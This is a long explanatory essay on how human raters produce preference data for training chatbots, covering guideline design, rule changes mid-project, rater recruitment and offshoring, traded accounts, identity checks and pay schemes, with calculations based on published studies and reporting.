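Suppose a researcher decides that honest answers admit uncertainty and writes ten training examples for raters. In nine of them, the better answer contains a phrase like "I'm not sure". A rater who always picks the hedged answer will score 90 percent on any test with the same mix, without understanding the definition. The shortcut is fast and reviewers accept the results, so the rater keeps using it on the job, and the researcher ends up paying for data that favors hedging. A few examples in which the hedged answer is worse, such as a chatbot saying it isn't sure whether Paris is in France, would have exposed the shortcut during training.

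Reviewers also influence how raters work, regardless of the written instructions. A former worker on Scale's platform Outlier told Communications Workers of America researchers that managers treated subjective projects as if they were objective, and that reviewers without relevant expertise had marked down answers in the worker's own field. A rater in that position learns what the reviewer likes. Raters also learn from each other. Dzieza describes a Kenyan worker, Victor, who held impromptu video calls to show others how to do a new task. These calls probably help most of the time, but if Victor misreads a rule, everyone on the call may misread it the same way.

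Researchers sometimes deliberately ask raters to prioritize something other than their final goal. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI study behind InstructGPT, raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data. In the final evaluations, the researchers asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Anyone who reuses such data for work on honesty needs to know which priorities the raters were given.

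Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had raters rank answers to provocative questions twice, once for safety and once for helpfulness. Their guideline contains the line "However, we do not consider Honesty!" The guideline makes exceptions for law, morality and personal safety. In one worked example, a chatbot asked what happened on January 6th described an election in Ukraine. The researchers counted this answer as safe because the error had no bearing on those three subjects.

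The helpfulness ranking also left out correctness, and when two answers were about equally helpful, it favoured the more persuasive and credible one. Objective evidence could break a tie on safety, but otherwise the rankings did not penalise fluent but false answers about harmless subjects. That may be reasonable in a project about harm, but a lab that reused the rankings to train a generally honest chatbot could reward confident mistakes.

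### Conflicting criteria and odd rules

Most guidelines ask for several qualities at once. Ten qualities can conflict in 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and few guideline writers will write a rule for each. Ranking the qualities in a strict order settles every conflict, but often badly. If honesty always outranks helpfulness, for example, raters must prefer "I don't know" to a useful answer with one small overstatement.

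For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Their instructions listed six qualities in order of importance, from essence to style. They also said that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another, and that raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. The document therefore contained only part of the guideline, and if OpenAI had sent it to a vendor without the feedback, raters would have had a noticeably different task.

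Other rules are meant to keep ratings consistent but would puzzle an ordinary reader. When the same researchers had raters score summaries for accuracy from one to seven, they capped the score at five if a summary contained anything, however small, that the post didn't mention. Most people would forgive a trivial addition, but with the cap, raters don't have to decide how much an addition matters, which should make their scores agree more often. However, someone reading the results could misinterpret a five, since a summary can get that score when its only flaw is a trivial addition.

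The most extreme example comes from image labelling. In 2023 Dzieza signed up for a Remotasks project that required workers to mark clothes in social-media photos, but only real items that real people could wear. He got a test question wrong because he reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph of a dress. The project counted photographs and mirror reflections of clothes as clothes. When he reached the paid work, he found that updates had expanded the instructions to 43 printed pages. Workers had to label leggings but not tights, shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armour.

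Manuals like that grow unplanned as customers add rules. A former Scale employee told Dzieza that the rules start out relatively simple, but then the customer gets a thousand images back and several engineers begin to argue about them. If they find that some workers marked reflected shirts and others didn't, an engineer sends the vendor another rule, because an image model can't learn from inconsistent labels.

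Only part of this carries over to preference data. A reward model can work despite some inconsistency between raters, so researchers have less reason to settle every edge case like the mirrors. But guidelines for chatbots can grow in the same way, as researchers read the first batch, disagree about some pairs and add a rule for each. Long guidelines may do more harm there, because a rater who compares two answers has to weigh all the relevant rules together, while a worker can apply the rule about mirrors on its own. Someone with 43 pages and little paid time to read them will probably fall back on the few rules that are easiest to check.

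### Rules that change during the work

In 2025, American data workers complained about how often instructions changed. A fact checker in Florida described "3-4 revisions back to back to back" to Communications Workers of America researchers and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of all poor or unusable work. That is one person's guess, but a lab could fix poor instructions. The organisers recruited the survey's 160 workers through social media and worker networks, and 86 percent of them found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear.

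A Texas worker for GlobalLogic, the vendor that supplies Google's Gemini raters, had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers arriving each day. If the answer key for such a test reflects one reviewer's judgement, a rater can only reach 97 percent by predicting that reviewer's answers.

In late 2024, Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow the pharmacology in an answer can still judge its tone, so labels from after the change may depend more on whether an answer sounds honest.

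At Mercor in 2026, lawyers, designers and scientists complained that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. A television producer said that a careful request for guidance on Slack could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes in reply, with the caption "Use your judgment". Workers believed they could lose the job if they judged wrongly. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, people on another vendor's project worried that they could be removed for missing an update at midnight. Raters who fear removal have good reason to choose whatever seems safest.

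### Does contact with researchers help?

The best evidence comes from two OpenAI projects on summaries, a year apart. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues bought their ratings from Scale AI. They sent Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves, and received the raters' choices through a software interface. Each rater chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. They agreed with Scale's raters 46 percent of the time on Reddit summaries and 38 percent of the time on a second task, which was to pick the text with the most positive sentiment.

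The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 percent of what it wrote for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Raters nevertheless preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying, so the raters had arguably followed the instructions. Copying does help keep a summary accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, against 11 and 20 for a version that copied less. But the researchers also suspected that some raters checked only for copied text because that was quick.

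They called the result a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality raters had judged. Some of this 2019 mismatch may have come from poor reference summaries. In the 2020 project, raters again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and when Stiennon and colleagues checked by hand, they generally agreed with the raters.

The 2020 team, which included several of the same people, kept much closer contact with its raters. It hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour. Before writing instructions, the researchers made many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements. New raters then received paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary a researcher had chosen and why. During the project, the researchers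 answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements with a rater by video.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These raters chose between two summaries instead of four, so they would have agreed half the time by chance. A rough correction makes the two projects easier to compare:

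agreement above chance = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Project and task | Agreement expected by chance | Between researchers | Between raters and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, sentiment | 25% | 60% (0.47 above chance) | 38% (0.17) |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | 25% | 60% (0.47) | 46% (0.28) |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | 50% | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

After the correction, agreement between researchers is almost the same in both projects, while agreement between raters and researchers roughly doubles on Reddit summaries. The margins of error on 77 and 73 percent overlap, so the 2020 raters didn't clearly beat the researchers. The results suggest that contact may have helped, but they don't prove it, because the researchers also changed who did the rating, built their own website and stopped collecting data continuously while the model trained. They also kept raters who agreed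 with them and fired the worst performers, which would raise agreement even if nobody had learned anything in the chat room.

The InstructGPT study gives another reason for caution, because its careful procedure didn't make raters agree more with each other. Its training raters, who passed a screening test and worked closely with the researchers, agreed 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement among raters, not with researchers, so the procedure may still have brought the training raters closer to what OpenAI wanted.

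In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and about 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed. This may explain why DeepMind's weekly rerating meetings for Sparrow were worth the time, although it is easier to agree on a pair after discussing it than to agree on a new one. Researchers' discussions help raters only if someone turns them into instructions or worked examples and sends those to the raters.

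Raters also need a way to reach the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Then a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write almost nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any rater could halt a training run that was going wrong.

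### Questions that went through the vendor

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues dealt with their 70 or so raters only through a vendor, AIJet Data. The vendor collected the raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily in April and May 2023.

At the start of the project, raters had to decide whether each answer was safe and rank the answers for safety and helpfulness in one pass. Researchers and raters disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer could still be harmless, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control. For two weeks the researchers rejected every batch, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings in person. The researchers then split the work into two stages. Raters first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation or animal abuse, and then ranked the answers.

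Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 percent after the split, though Ji and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean percentage points. Starting from 65 percent, a rise of 15 percentage points would give 80 percent, while a relative rise of 15 percent would give about 75. Over two months agreement climbed from between 60 and 70 percent to between 88 and 92 percent, and the researchers credited much of this to simpler questions. But the raters had also had two months of practice, their own questions had been reaching the researchers nearly every day, and no group kept the old task for comparison.

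The final figure also depends on the vendor's own reviewers, who inspected batches before the researchers did. In the larger published dataset, raters judging the same material agreed 81.68 percent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.39 percent of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 60.91 percent on which was more harmless. Breaking a question into parts evidently helped raters judge safety consistently, but it helped much less with comparisons, which a reward model learns from.

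Still, BeaverTails is encouraging for a lab that can't talk to raters directly. A vendor can pass raters' questions to the researchers if it does so daily and the researchers answer. In recent accounts, raters' questions don't get as far as the researchers. These accounts come from workers, who can't measure how well their ratings agree with the lab's. A screenwriter featured by Longreads (2026) recalls waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through a task with a reviewer, which is more help than many raters get.

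A lab could settle much of this with an experiment. It could randomly assign half of 80 new raters to a chat room with a researcher, give the other half only a team lead, and have everyone judge the same 50 pairs that the researchers have already rated. At $10 a rating, the 4,000 ratings would cost $40,000.

### A rule that changes halfway through a batch

In the mountain example, suppose the original guideline told raters to prefer the answer with the correct figure, and halfway through the project the researcher changed it to favour the answer that admits uncertainty. Most pairs have the same winner under both rules, but in the conflicting pairs the old rule picks A and the new rule picks B.

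If raters judged 60 percent of the conflicting pairs under the old rule and 40 percent under the new one, and followed the instructions perfectly, A wins 60 percent of the records. Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and let p be the chance of a rater picking A under Bradley and Terry's formula. Training tries to make this average loss as small as possible:

L = −0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1 − p)

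The slope of the loss with respect to d is p − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when p is 0.6. The gap between the scores is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. The old rule alone would have pushed p towards 1, and the new rule alone towards 0. The reward model has learned a mild preference for A that matches neither version of the guideline.

Reinforcement learning will make the chatbot write answers like A more than 60 percent of the time, because it keeps favouring the higher-scoring answer and only the penalty for drifting from the original model limits this. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the best strategy under the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used favours A by exp(0.41 / β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.35, the heaviest penalty they list, the ratio is about 3 to 1. With 0.05, the setting for their main runs, it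 is more than 3,000 to 1. Real training won't reach that optimum, but it will move towards it, so the chatbot will mostly write answers like A even though the researcher changed the rule to get more answers like B.

The usual accuracy figures would barely reveal the problem. Suppose conflicting pairs make up a tenth of the data, and the reward model predicts raters' choices 75 percent of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 73.5 percent, which looks like ordinary disagreement between raters. If the topics also changed halfway through, the model may instead learn the old rule for geography and the new one for medicine.

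### Keeping track of versions

Preventing this is mostly a matter of keeping records:

1. Give every version of the guideline a number. A clarification that a team lead posts in Slack counts as a new version if it could change anyone's choice.
2. Store the version number with each label. Record the version the rater actually had on screen, because the vendor may take days to pass on an update.
3. Keep a fixed sample of about 300 pairs, and include 150 on which the old and new rules disagree. Have the same raters judge the sample before and after each change.
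4. Compare the results with the researchers' own choices before resuming the batch.

After a successful change, most of the 150 conflicting pairs should switch winners, and most of the other pairs should keep theirs. Raters don't repeat their own choices perfectly, so the lab should also have them judge the sample twice under an unchanged guideline to measure the normal rate of switching. If 80 percent of the conflicting pairs switch, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If only 30 percent switch, the raters haven't read or understood the update.

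Stiennon and colleagues used a lighter check for what they called labeler drift, a gradual shift in raters' criteria. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. They tracked how often raters chose each kind, and the rate stayed fairly constant. This check can detect a general shift in taste, but it can miss two groups of raters shifting in opposite directions. Repeating identical pairs would reveal those shifts.

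The instructions also need a new version number when the form of the question changes, such as from scores to comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which people expressed significantly different preferences through ratings than through rankings. Switching between them may therefore change a lab's results even if the rules stay the same.

Version numbers also make mistakes cheaper to repair, because researchers can use them to find the labels that followed the old rule. If the rule changes 60 percent of the way through an order of 100,000 comparisons, 60,000 labels follow the old one, and rerating them all at $10 each costs $600,000. If the two rules conflict on a tenth of those pairs and the researchers can pick them out, perhaps with a model that applies both rules, rerating costs $60,000.

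Rules are easiest to change between batches. Ziegler and colleagues came to favour separate batches after collecting ratings while the model trained, because a poor rater's choices might already have shaped the reward model by the time Scale identified that person. Ratings from people who misunderstood a rule change could affect the model in the same way before anyone noticed. A new rule that is only slightly better than the old one can usually wait until the current batch is finished.

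## Recruiting raters and knowing who they are

The researcher writes the guideline, but the vendor usually chooses the raters who apply it. A contract may specify native Spanish speakers who live in Spain, or practising cardiologists. The vendor then has to find these people, test them and assign them to the project, and the lab seldom sees how it does this.

### From sign-up to a first project

Most platforms start with an open form. According to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, applicants typically enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the number, supply identity and tax documents, and set up payment, usually through PayPal. A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier also had to upload a CV, share a LinkedIn profile and answer some questions, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. Other raters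 come through acquaintances. Arends and Cleary, who investigated recruitment in Africa, report that the platform Mindrift pays workers a fee if the people they refer pass its quality checks. Referral links open a different form from the normal one, though Mindrift says it assesses everyone the same way.

Training comes next, and raters often do it unpaid. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe recounts that a mathematics student sat through two unpaid hours of onboarding and an hour-long webinar before Outlier gave him any work. In a lawsuit against Surge, workers allege that the company demanded "off-the-clock" training (The National, 2025). On a project that provides ten hours of work, two unpaid hours reduce pay from $25 an hour to about $21. Unpaid training gives raters a reason to skim the instructions, and people who can't afford to work for nothing may drop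 out before anyone sees how well they judge.

Several vendors now use AI to interview applicants. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* describes how Mercor's AI interviewer, a male voice called Melvin, asked a content marketer called Katya specific questions about her CV. Weeks later she got an offer, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. According to bianet, AI interviewers also count filler words and words per minute, and try to infer from cadence and enunciation how logically someone thinks.

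Bianet cites no evidence that cadence predicts careful rating, and a fast, fluent speaker could well be a careless reader. Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2 percent of applicants, but that figure depends as much on how many people apply as on how good the accepted ones are. A lab that wants raters who notice confidently stated mistakes would learn more by asking applicants to find five of them.

Vendors can assign even good applicants to the wrong project. Katya first wrote rubrics for Mercor. When that project ended, Mercor offered her another, grading a chatbot's conversations with real users, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. The introductory Zoom call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Someone who teaches English there would probably have judged the tone better.

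Vendors don't always check credentials. Inc. magazine, in a story Landymore summarised for Futurism, used internal documents and accounts from former contractors to describe a programme Scale ran for Google from March 2023 to April 2024. Google was supposed to get experts, but a former manager of the review queue said that nobody verified the degrees customers required. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had removed spam before anything reached customers. Removing spam doesn't show that raters had the required degrees, since a rater without one can write plausible answers. Scale now promises buyers "verified domain experts". A lab can ask how a vendor checked each credential, and for American doctors it can have someone look up the licence with the state medical board.

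### Why the work moved offshore, and kept moving

The Washington Post reported that Remotasks recruited in the Philippines from 2017, and that by 2023 the great majority of its workforce was in Asia, Africa and Latin America. As Venezuela's economy collapsed, educated people there signed up for the work to earn dollars, and by 2018 Venezuelans made up as much as 75 percent of the workforce at companies such as Scale, according to Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, describes a Remotasks programme that offered Venezuelans training and a minimum hourly wage from March 2020 to April 2021.

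In an economic crisis, a vendor can recruit people who have degrees and internet connections but few other job options. Recruiting in a second country also gives the vendor a cheaper option than the first. Filipino workers told The Washington Post that they could earn as much as $200 a week at first, but that pay fell around 2021, when Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, according to The Tynan Files. The timing suggests a link between the expansion and the lower pay, but the dates match only loosely because the Venezuelan programme had started a year earlier. Kenya was another large base until Remotasks left in March 2024.

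The type of work has changed too. Early Remotasks jobs were mostly image labelling, which needs patience more than expertise. As labs began to buy expert ratings, and some customers wanted people in the United States for sensitive material, vendors added expensive specialists in rich countries and kept cheaper workers elsewhere.

By November 2026, Outlier was advertising up to $7.50 an hour for Tagalog work in the Philippines, $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania, and $180 for work by physicians in the United States. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years, collected these rates for an essay in Rest of World, which Infobae summarises.

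The top rate is 24 times the bottom one, but the two are for different work, although Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* describes it as the same. A cardiologist on Outlier designs complex heart cases, checks reports written by AI and ranks the model's answers, while the Tagalog advertisement is for someone who knows the language. A fair comparison would need the same task at the same level of qualification, for example Tagalog raters in Manila and in Los Angeles. Qualifications matter as well as place, since AFP (2025) found Outlier listing $30 to $50 an hour for experts in fields that included the Malay language. All of these figures are advertised rates, and raters may earn less.

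However, some of the pay gap is deliberate. Scale AI said in its 2023 statement on Remotasks that its economists analyse pay every quarter and consider local rent, healthcare and transport. It also works with the Global Living Wage Coalition, which estimates what a decent living costs in different places. Under this method, two people doing identical work in Nairobi and Chicago would normally earn different amounts. A reasonable argument for this is that $7.50 buys more in Manila than in Chicago. But nobody outside the company can say how large the difference is without a comparison of pay for identical jobs.

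### Surge's test of Google's emotion labels

Many buyers suspect that raters in another country will mislabel data. The best-known example comes from Surge AI, which sells an alternative. In 2022 it examined GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters had sorted into 27 emotions. Surge asked its own raters whether the original labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and counted 308 serious errors.

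Surge blamed the errors on two features of Google's method. Raters saw each comment without the subreddit (themed forum) it came from or the post it answered. They were also all native English speakers from India, and Surge argued that they didn't know American slang, politics or Reddit jokes. Surge's post ends by recommending its own labelling service, so the company had an interest in a high error count and in both explanations.

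Surge found 308 errors in 1,000 comments, a large enough sample that sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. But it can't separate its two explanations, missing context and unfamiliar culture, because it tested neither alone. Its raters also judged labels that somebody else had already chosen, for an employer that suspected those labels were bad. Surge calls Google's raters "non-fluent" in one place, although it quotes Google's statement that they were native speakers.

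A proper test would have four groups: Indian and American raters, each with and without the surrounding thread. Three ratings per comment in each group would take 12,000 ratings. If showing Indian raters the thread helped as much as switching to American raters did, the lab could keep its current raters and show them the thread.

Surge's examples suggest that several different things went wrong:

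- Someone labelled "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval. Surge had no explanation beyond poor quality control, and carelessness or a slip of the mouse seems likeliest.
- A comment about a man's "traps" makes no sense until the reader learns that it came from a bodybuilding forum, where the word means the trapezius muscles. Almost anyone could get this wrong without the context.
- "Hi dying, I'm dad!" got the label neutral, where Surge wanted amusement. A rater who didn't recognise the joke lacked context, but another might have recognised it and found it unfunny.

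A lab can often tell these cases apart by sending the item back to the same rater. If the rater changes the label after seeing the thread, the original screen lacked context. If the rater gives a different answer a week later with nothing changed, the first choice was careless or the item was a close call. If the rater repeats the choice and gives a sensible reason, the rater disagrees with the researcher. Retraining would only teach the rater to imitate the researcher, so the lab has to decide whose opinion the chatbot should reflect.

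Adding raters doesn't help if none of them knows the joke. *Google Emotions*, a separate search for errors in the same data, reports that Google had 82 raters and that at least three were supposed to check each comment.

### Did offshore raters teach chatbots to say "delve"?

A rater's preference for one word over another can affect a chatbot, even though it isn't an error. In abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, almost certainly because scientists were writing with chatbots. Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian in 2024 that the chatbots' use of the word came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common.

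Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for support in collections of English from different countries. They checked 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and found no variety of English in which these were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the collections contain about a million words each. The four forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words in PubMed in 2020. If ordinary English is similar, a country that used the word five times as often would have only about four more occurrences in its collection.

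Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts, one with several of the overused words and one without. After they removed inattentive participants, the remaining 607 relevant choices showed no significant preference overall. When an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, people chose the other version about 58 percent of the time. They suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. If so, an experiment in 2024 can't show what raters liked before ChatGPT made that association common.

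*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a second, larger experiment by the same researchers, compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one before and one after training on human preferences and other fine-tuning. The later version used some words much more often, such as "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The researchers then recruited 400 people, 90 percent in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between abstracts with many or few of these words. They excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants preferred the abstracts with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

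Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant. It may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for this and gives the same 52.4 percent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95 percent range runs from 49.3 to 55.5 and includes an even split. The tiny p-value they report for that analysis compares the result with zero instead of 50 percent.

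If the preference is real, it matters despite its small size. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, an abstract preferred 52.4 percent of the time, as the wordier one was, scores about 0.1 points higher. With the penalty of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, a chatbot that was equally likely to write either version does best by writing the favoured one about seven times as often as the other.

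Neither experiment shows that location is the cause, because both recruited only in poorer countries, and people in London or Chicago might have chosen the same way. The second also did not test "delve" itself, because the researchers removed every abstract that contained it or any of the other 20 famous words. Juzek and Ward offer other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of these words were already spreading before chatbots existed. Raters in a hurry may also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, a problem with the task that could occur anywhere.

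A direct test would have raters in several countries judge the same pairs, with the same pay and time limits. Detecting a difference of 2.4 points between two countries would take about 6,800 choices in each, and more once the analysis accounts for people who rate many pairs. Until someone runs this test, a lab that wants its model to use "delve" less often has little reason to think that moving the work to the United States would help.

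### Accounts for sale

A rater's location matters more when the question depends on it, such as whether a health answer sounds trustworthy to people in Spain. A lab can specify raters in Spain and still get someone in Nairobi, because people buy, rent and share accounts.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group that offered "verified" Outlier accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the resident's details to open an account. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through somebody's home connection. Platforms can recognise and block the addresses of ordinary VPN companies, but a residential proxy would make his traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. Outlier sent a confirmation to the Spanish phone and asked for photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they didn't establish whether the account would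 have worked.

The reporters also tried to buy an account. A seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50, and never delivered. Some sellers evidently defraud their buyers, so sellers' boasts about ten new accounts a day deserve little trust. The raters provide better evidence. When the reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40 percent of its earnings, six Kenyans discussed the offer. One shared images of past work on an Italian account, including the proxy's address. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

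Briefly's *AI training is booming* reprints findings from Business Insider, which counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to rater accounts. Business Insider also saw internal documents showing that Scale had been fighting duplicate accounts and disguised locations for years. Neither finding shows what share of raters use someone else's account.

Pay gaps between countries make account rental worthwhile for both sides. One seller told AlgorithmWatch that an account paid $35 an hour. If its owner keeps 60 percent, the owner gets $21 an hour and the rater gets $14, which is more than the advertised maximum for Swahili work in Tanzania and almost twice the maximum for Tagalog in the Philippines. If raters in both countries could earn $35 on their own accounts, they would have no financial reason to rent one, though some still would because the platform had suspended them or shut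 down in their country.

Sharing is sometimes more innocent. Posada interviewed a Venezuelan teacher, Rogelio, whose 13-year-old son discovered Remotasks and another platform, Hive, and earned 18 cents for a few hours of labelling. The family labelled images, and a customer would have had little way of knowing that a child had done some of the work.

Traded accounts make a lab's rater records less reliable. One rater ID may represent several people who share a login, so a sudden change in its choices could mean only that a different person took over. One person with several accounts may also supply all three ratings of a pair. A Kenyan with a mathematics degree may judge proofs well through a Canadian account, but can't report how an answer sounds to Canadians.

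### What the checks cost honest raters

No single check shows who made a particular choice, as the following comparison suggests.

| Check | What it can show | How people get past it | Cost to an honest rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document at sign-up | The named person exists | The owner passes, then hands over the login | A passport or ID scan in another company's files |
| Repeated face scan | The owner is present at that moment | The owner appears for the scan and leaves | Biometric data, interruptions, risk of a wrong suspension |
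| VPN block | The connection doesn't use a known VPN | A residential proxy | Trouble for people who use a VPN for privacy |
| Degree or licence confirmed by the issuer | The named person is qualified | Someone else does the work | Delay and paperwork |
| Ban on a whole country | Fewer visible connections from there | A proxy and a foreign account | Every honest rater there loses the work |
| Short live conversation about the task | This person understands it | A substitute takes over afterwards | An appointment, possibly unpaid |

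Scale has used most of these. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and looks for suspicious behaviour. The documents that Inc. obtained include instructions to reject or remove contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Former contractors said that some people came back through a VPN, so a country ban most affects people who are honest about where they live.

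In October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries over keystroke tracking and identity checks. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that Outlier workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to a firm called Persona, and that the complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. One worker told La Nación that she had gone through Persona's checks seven or eight times in two years. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that Scale calls the claims unfounded and says workers consent and its tools are standard protection against fraud.

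Repeated identity checks have a purpose, because a single check at sign-up can't catch an owner who later rents out the account. But they also carry a risk for workers, who can't change their faces after a leak as they could a password. Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*. A breach at Mercor in 2026 exposed recorded job interviews and facial data.

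Identity checks also lead to wrongful suspensions, and even a small error rate produces many of them. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts and 500 are traded. A check that catches 90 percent of the traded accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones will remove 450 traded accounts and 190 honest ones, so about 30 percent of the people it removes will have done nothing wrong. If the platform repeats the check eight times and the errors are independent, an honest rater has about a 15 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

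Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan labeller who later helped found a workers' association, lost her account without warning in late 2023. When she appealed, she got only generic automated replies and never reached a person, according to Faro de Vigo's *Joan Kinyua, antigua anotadora de datos* (2026). She doesn't say why the platform suspended her, and she had no way to find out. Unexplained suspensions like hers also give honest workers a reason to keep a spare account.

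A lab can reduce these costs by specifying only the traits its question needs. Comparing mathematical proofs requires people who can follow a proof, so banning raters from Kenya would only shrink the supply. But a study of how Spaniards react to health advice needs people in Spain, so a short video call with each rater is worth paying for. The lab should also require a person to review every flagged account before the removal becomes final. The 640 reviews in the example above would take about 107 hours at ten minutes each, and cost roughly $3,200 at $30 an hour.

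## Setting pay, time limits and volume targets

The vendor usually decides what raters earn and how long they may spend on a task, and the researcher may never see the figures. These decisions still affect the data, because raters need time to check a claim before choosing a response, and only some pay schemes compensate them for that time.

### What each scheme rewards

A piece rate is a fixed sum for each finished task. At $2.50 a task, a rater who takes ten minutes earns $15 an hour, one who spends half an hour checking the facts in both answers earns $5, and one who glances at them for three minutes earns $50. The lab receives the same record from all three if they pick the same answer.

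Plain hourly pay doesn't penalize raters for checking their work, but it also pays people who do nothing, so vendors often add a target time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, describes how Outlier does this with an on-screen timer. When the target time is up, the rater can abandon the task and stop earning, or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, a rater who still hasn't finished when the overtime ends gets nothing for the whole task. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other before time ran out, and faced losing the entire fee. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

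A volume bonus is an extra payment for finishing a set number of tasks by a deadline. The table shows what a rater would earn per hour under each scheme if work never ran out, overtime paid half, and a rater on the bonus scheme worked ten hours in the day. The rates are invented but plausible.

| Pay scheme | 3-minute glance | 10-minute reading | 30-minute fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 a task | $50 | $15 | $5 |
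| $15 an hour, no target | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $15 an hour, 10-minute target, then half pay | $15 | $15 | $10 |
| $2.50 a task, plus $100 for 200 tasks in a day | $60 | $15 | $5 |

With a ten-minute target, raters have no financial reason to finish a pair in three minutes, but they lose money on any pair that needs more than ten. Those are often the pairs where a fluent answer contains a mistake.

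Each pay scheme encourages a different shortcut. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues had workers search graphs of a star's brightness for dips that could mean a planet was passing in front of it. They paid some workers per graph, some for their time, and some for each dip they marked. To prevent rushing, idling and excessive marking, they made everyone spend at least five seconds on a graph, ended the session after three minutes of inactivity, and allowed no more than eight marks per graph. Similarly, a lab that pays rubric authors for each criterion should expect long rubrics full of trivial criteria.

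### Late, reduced and missing pay

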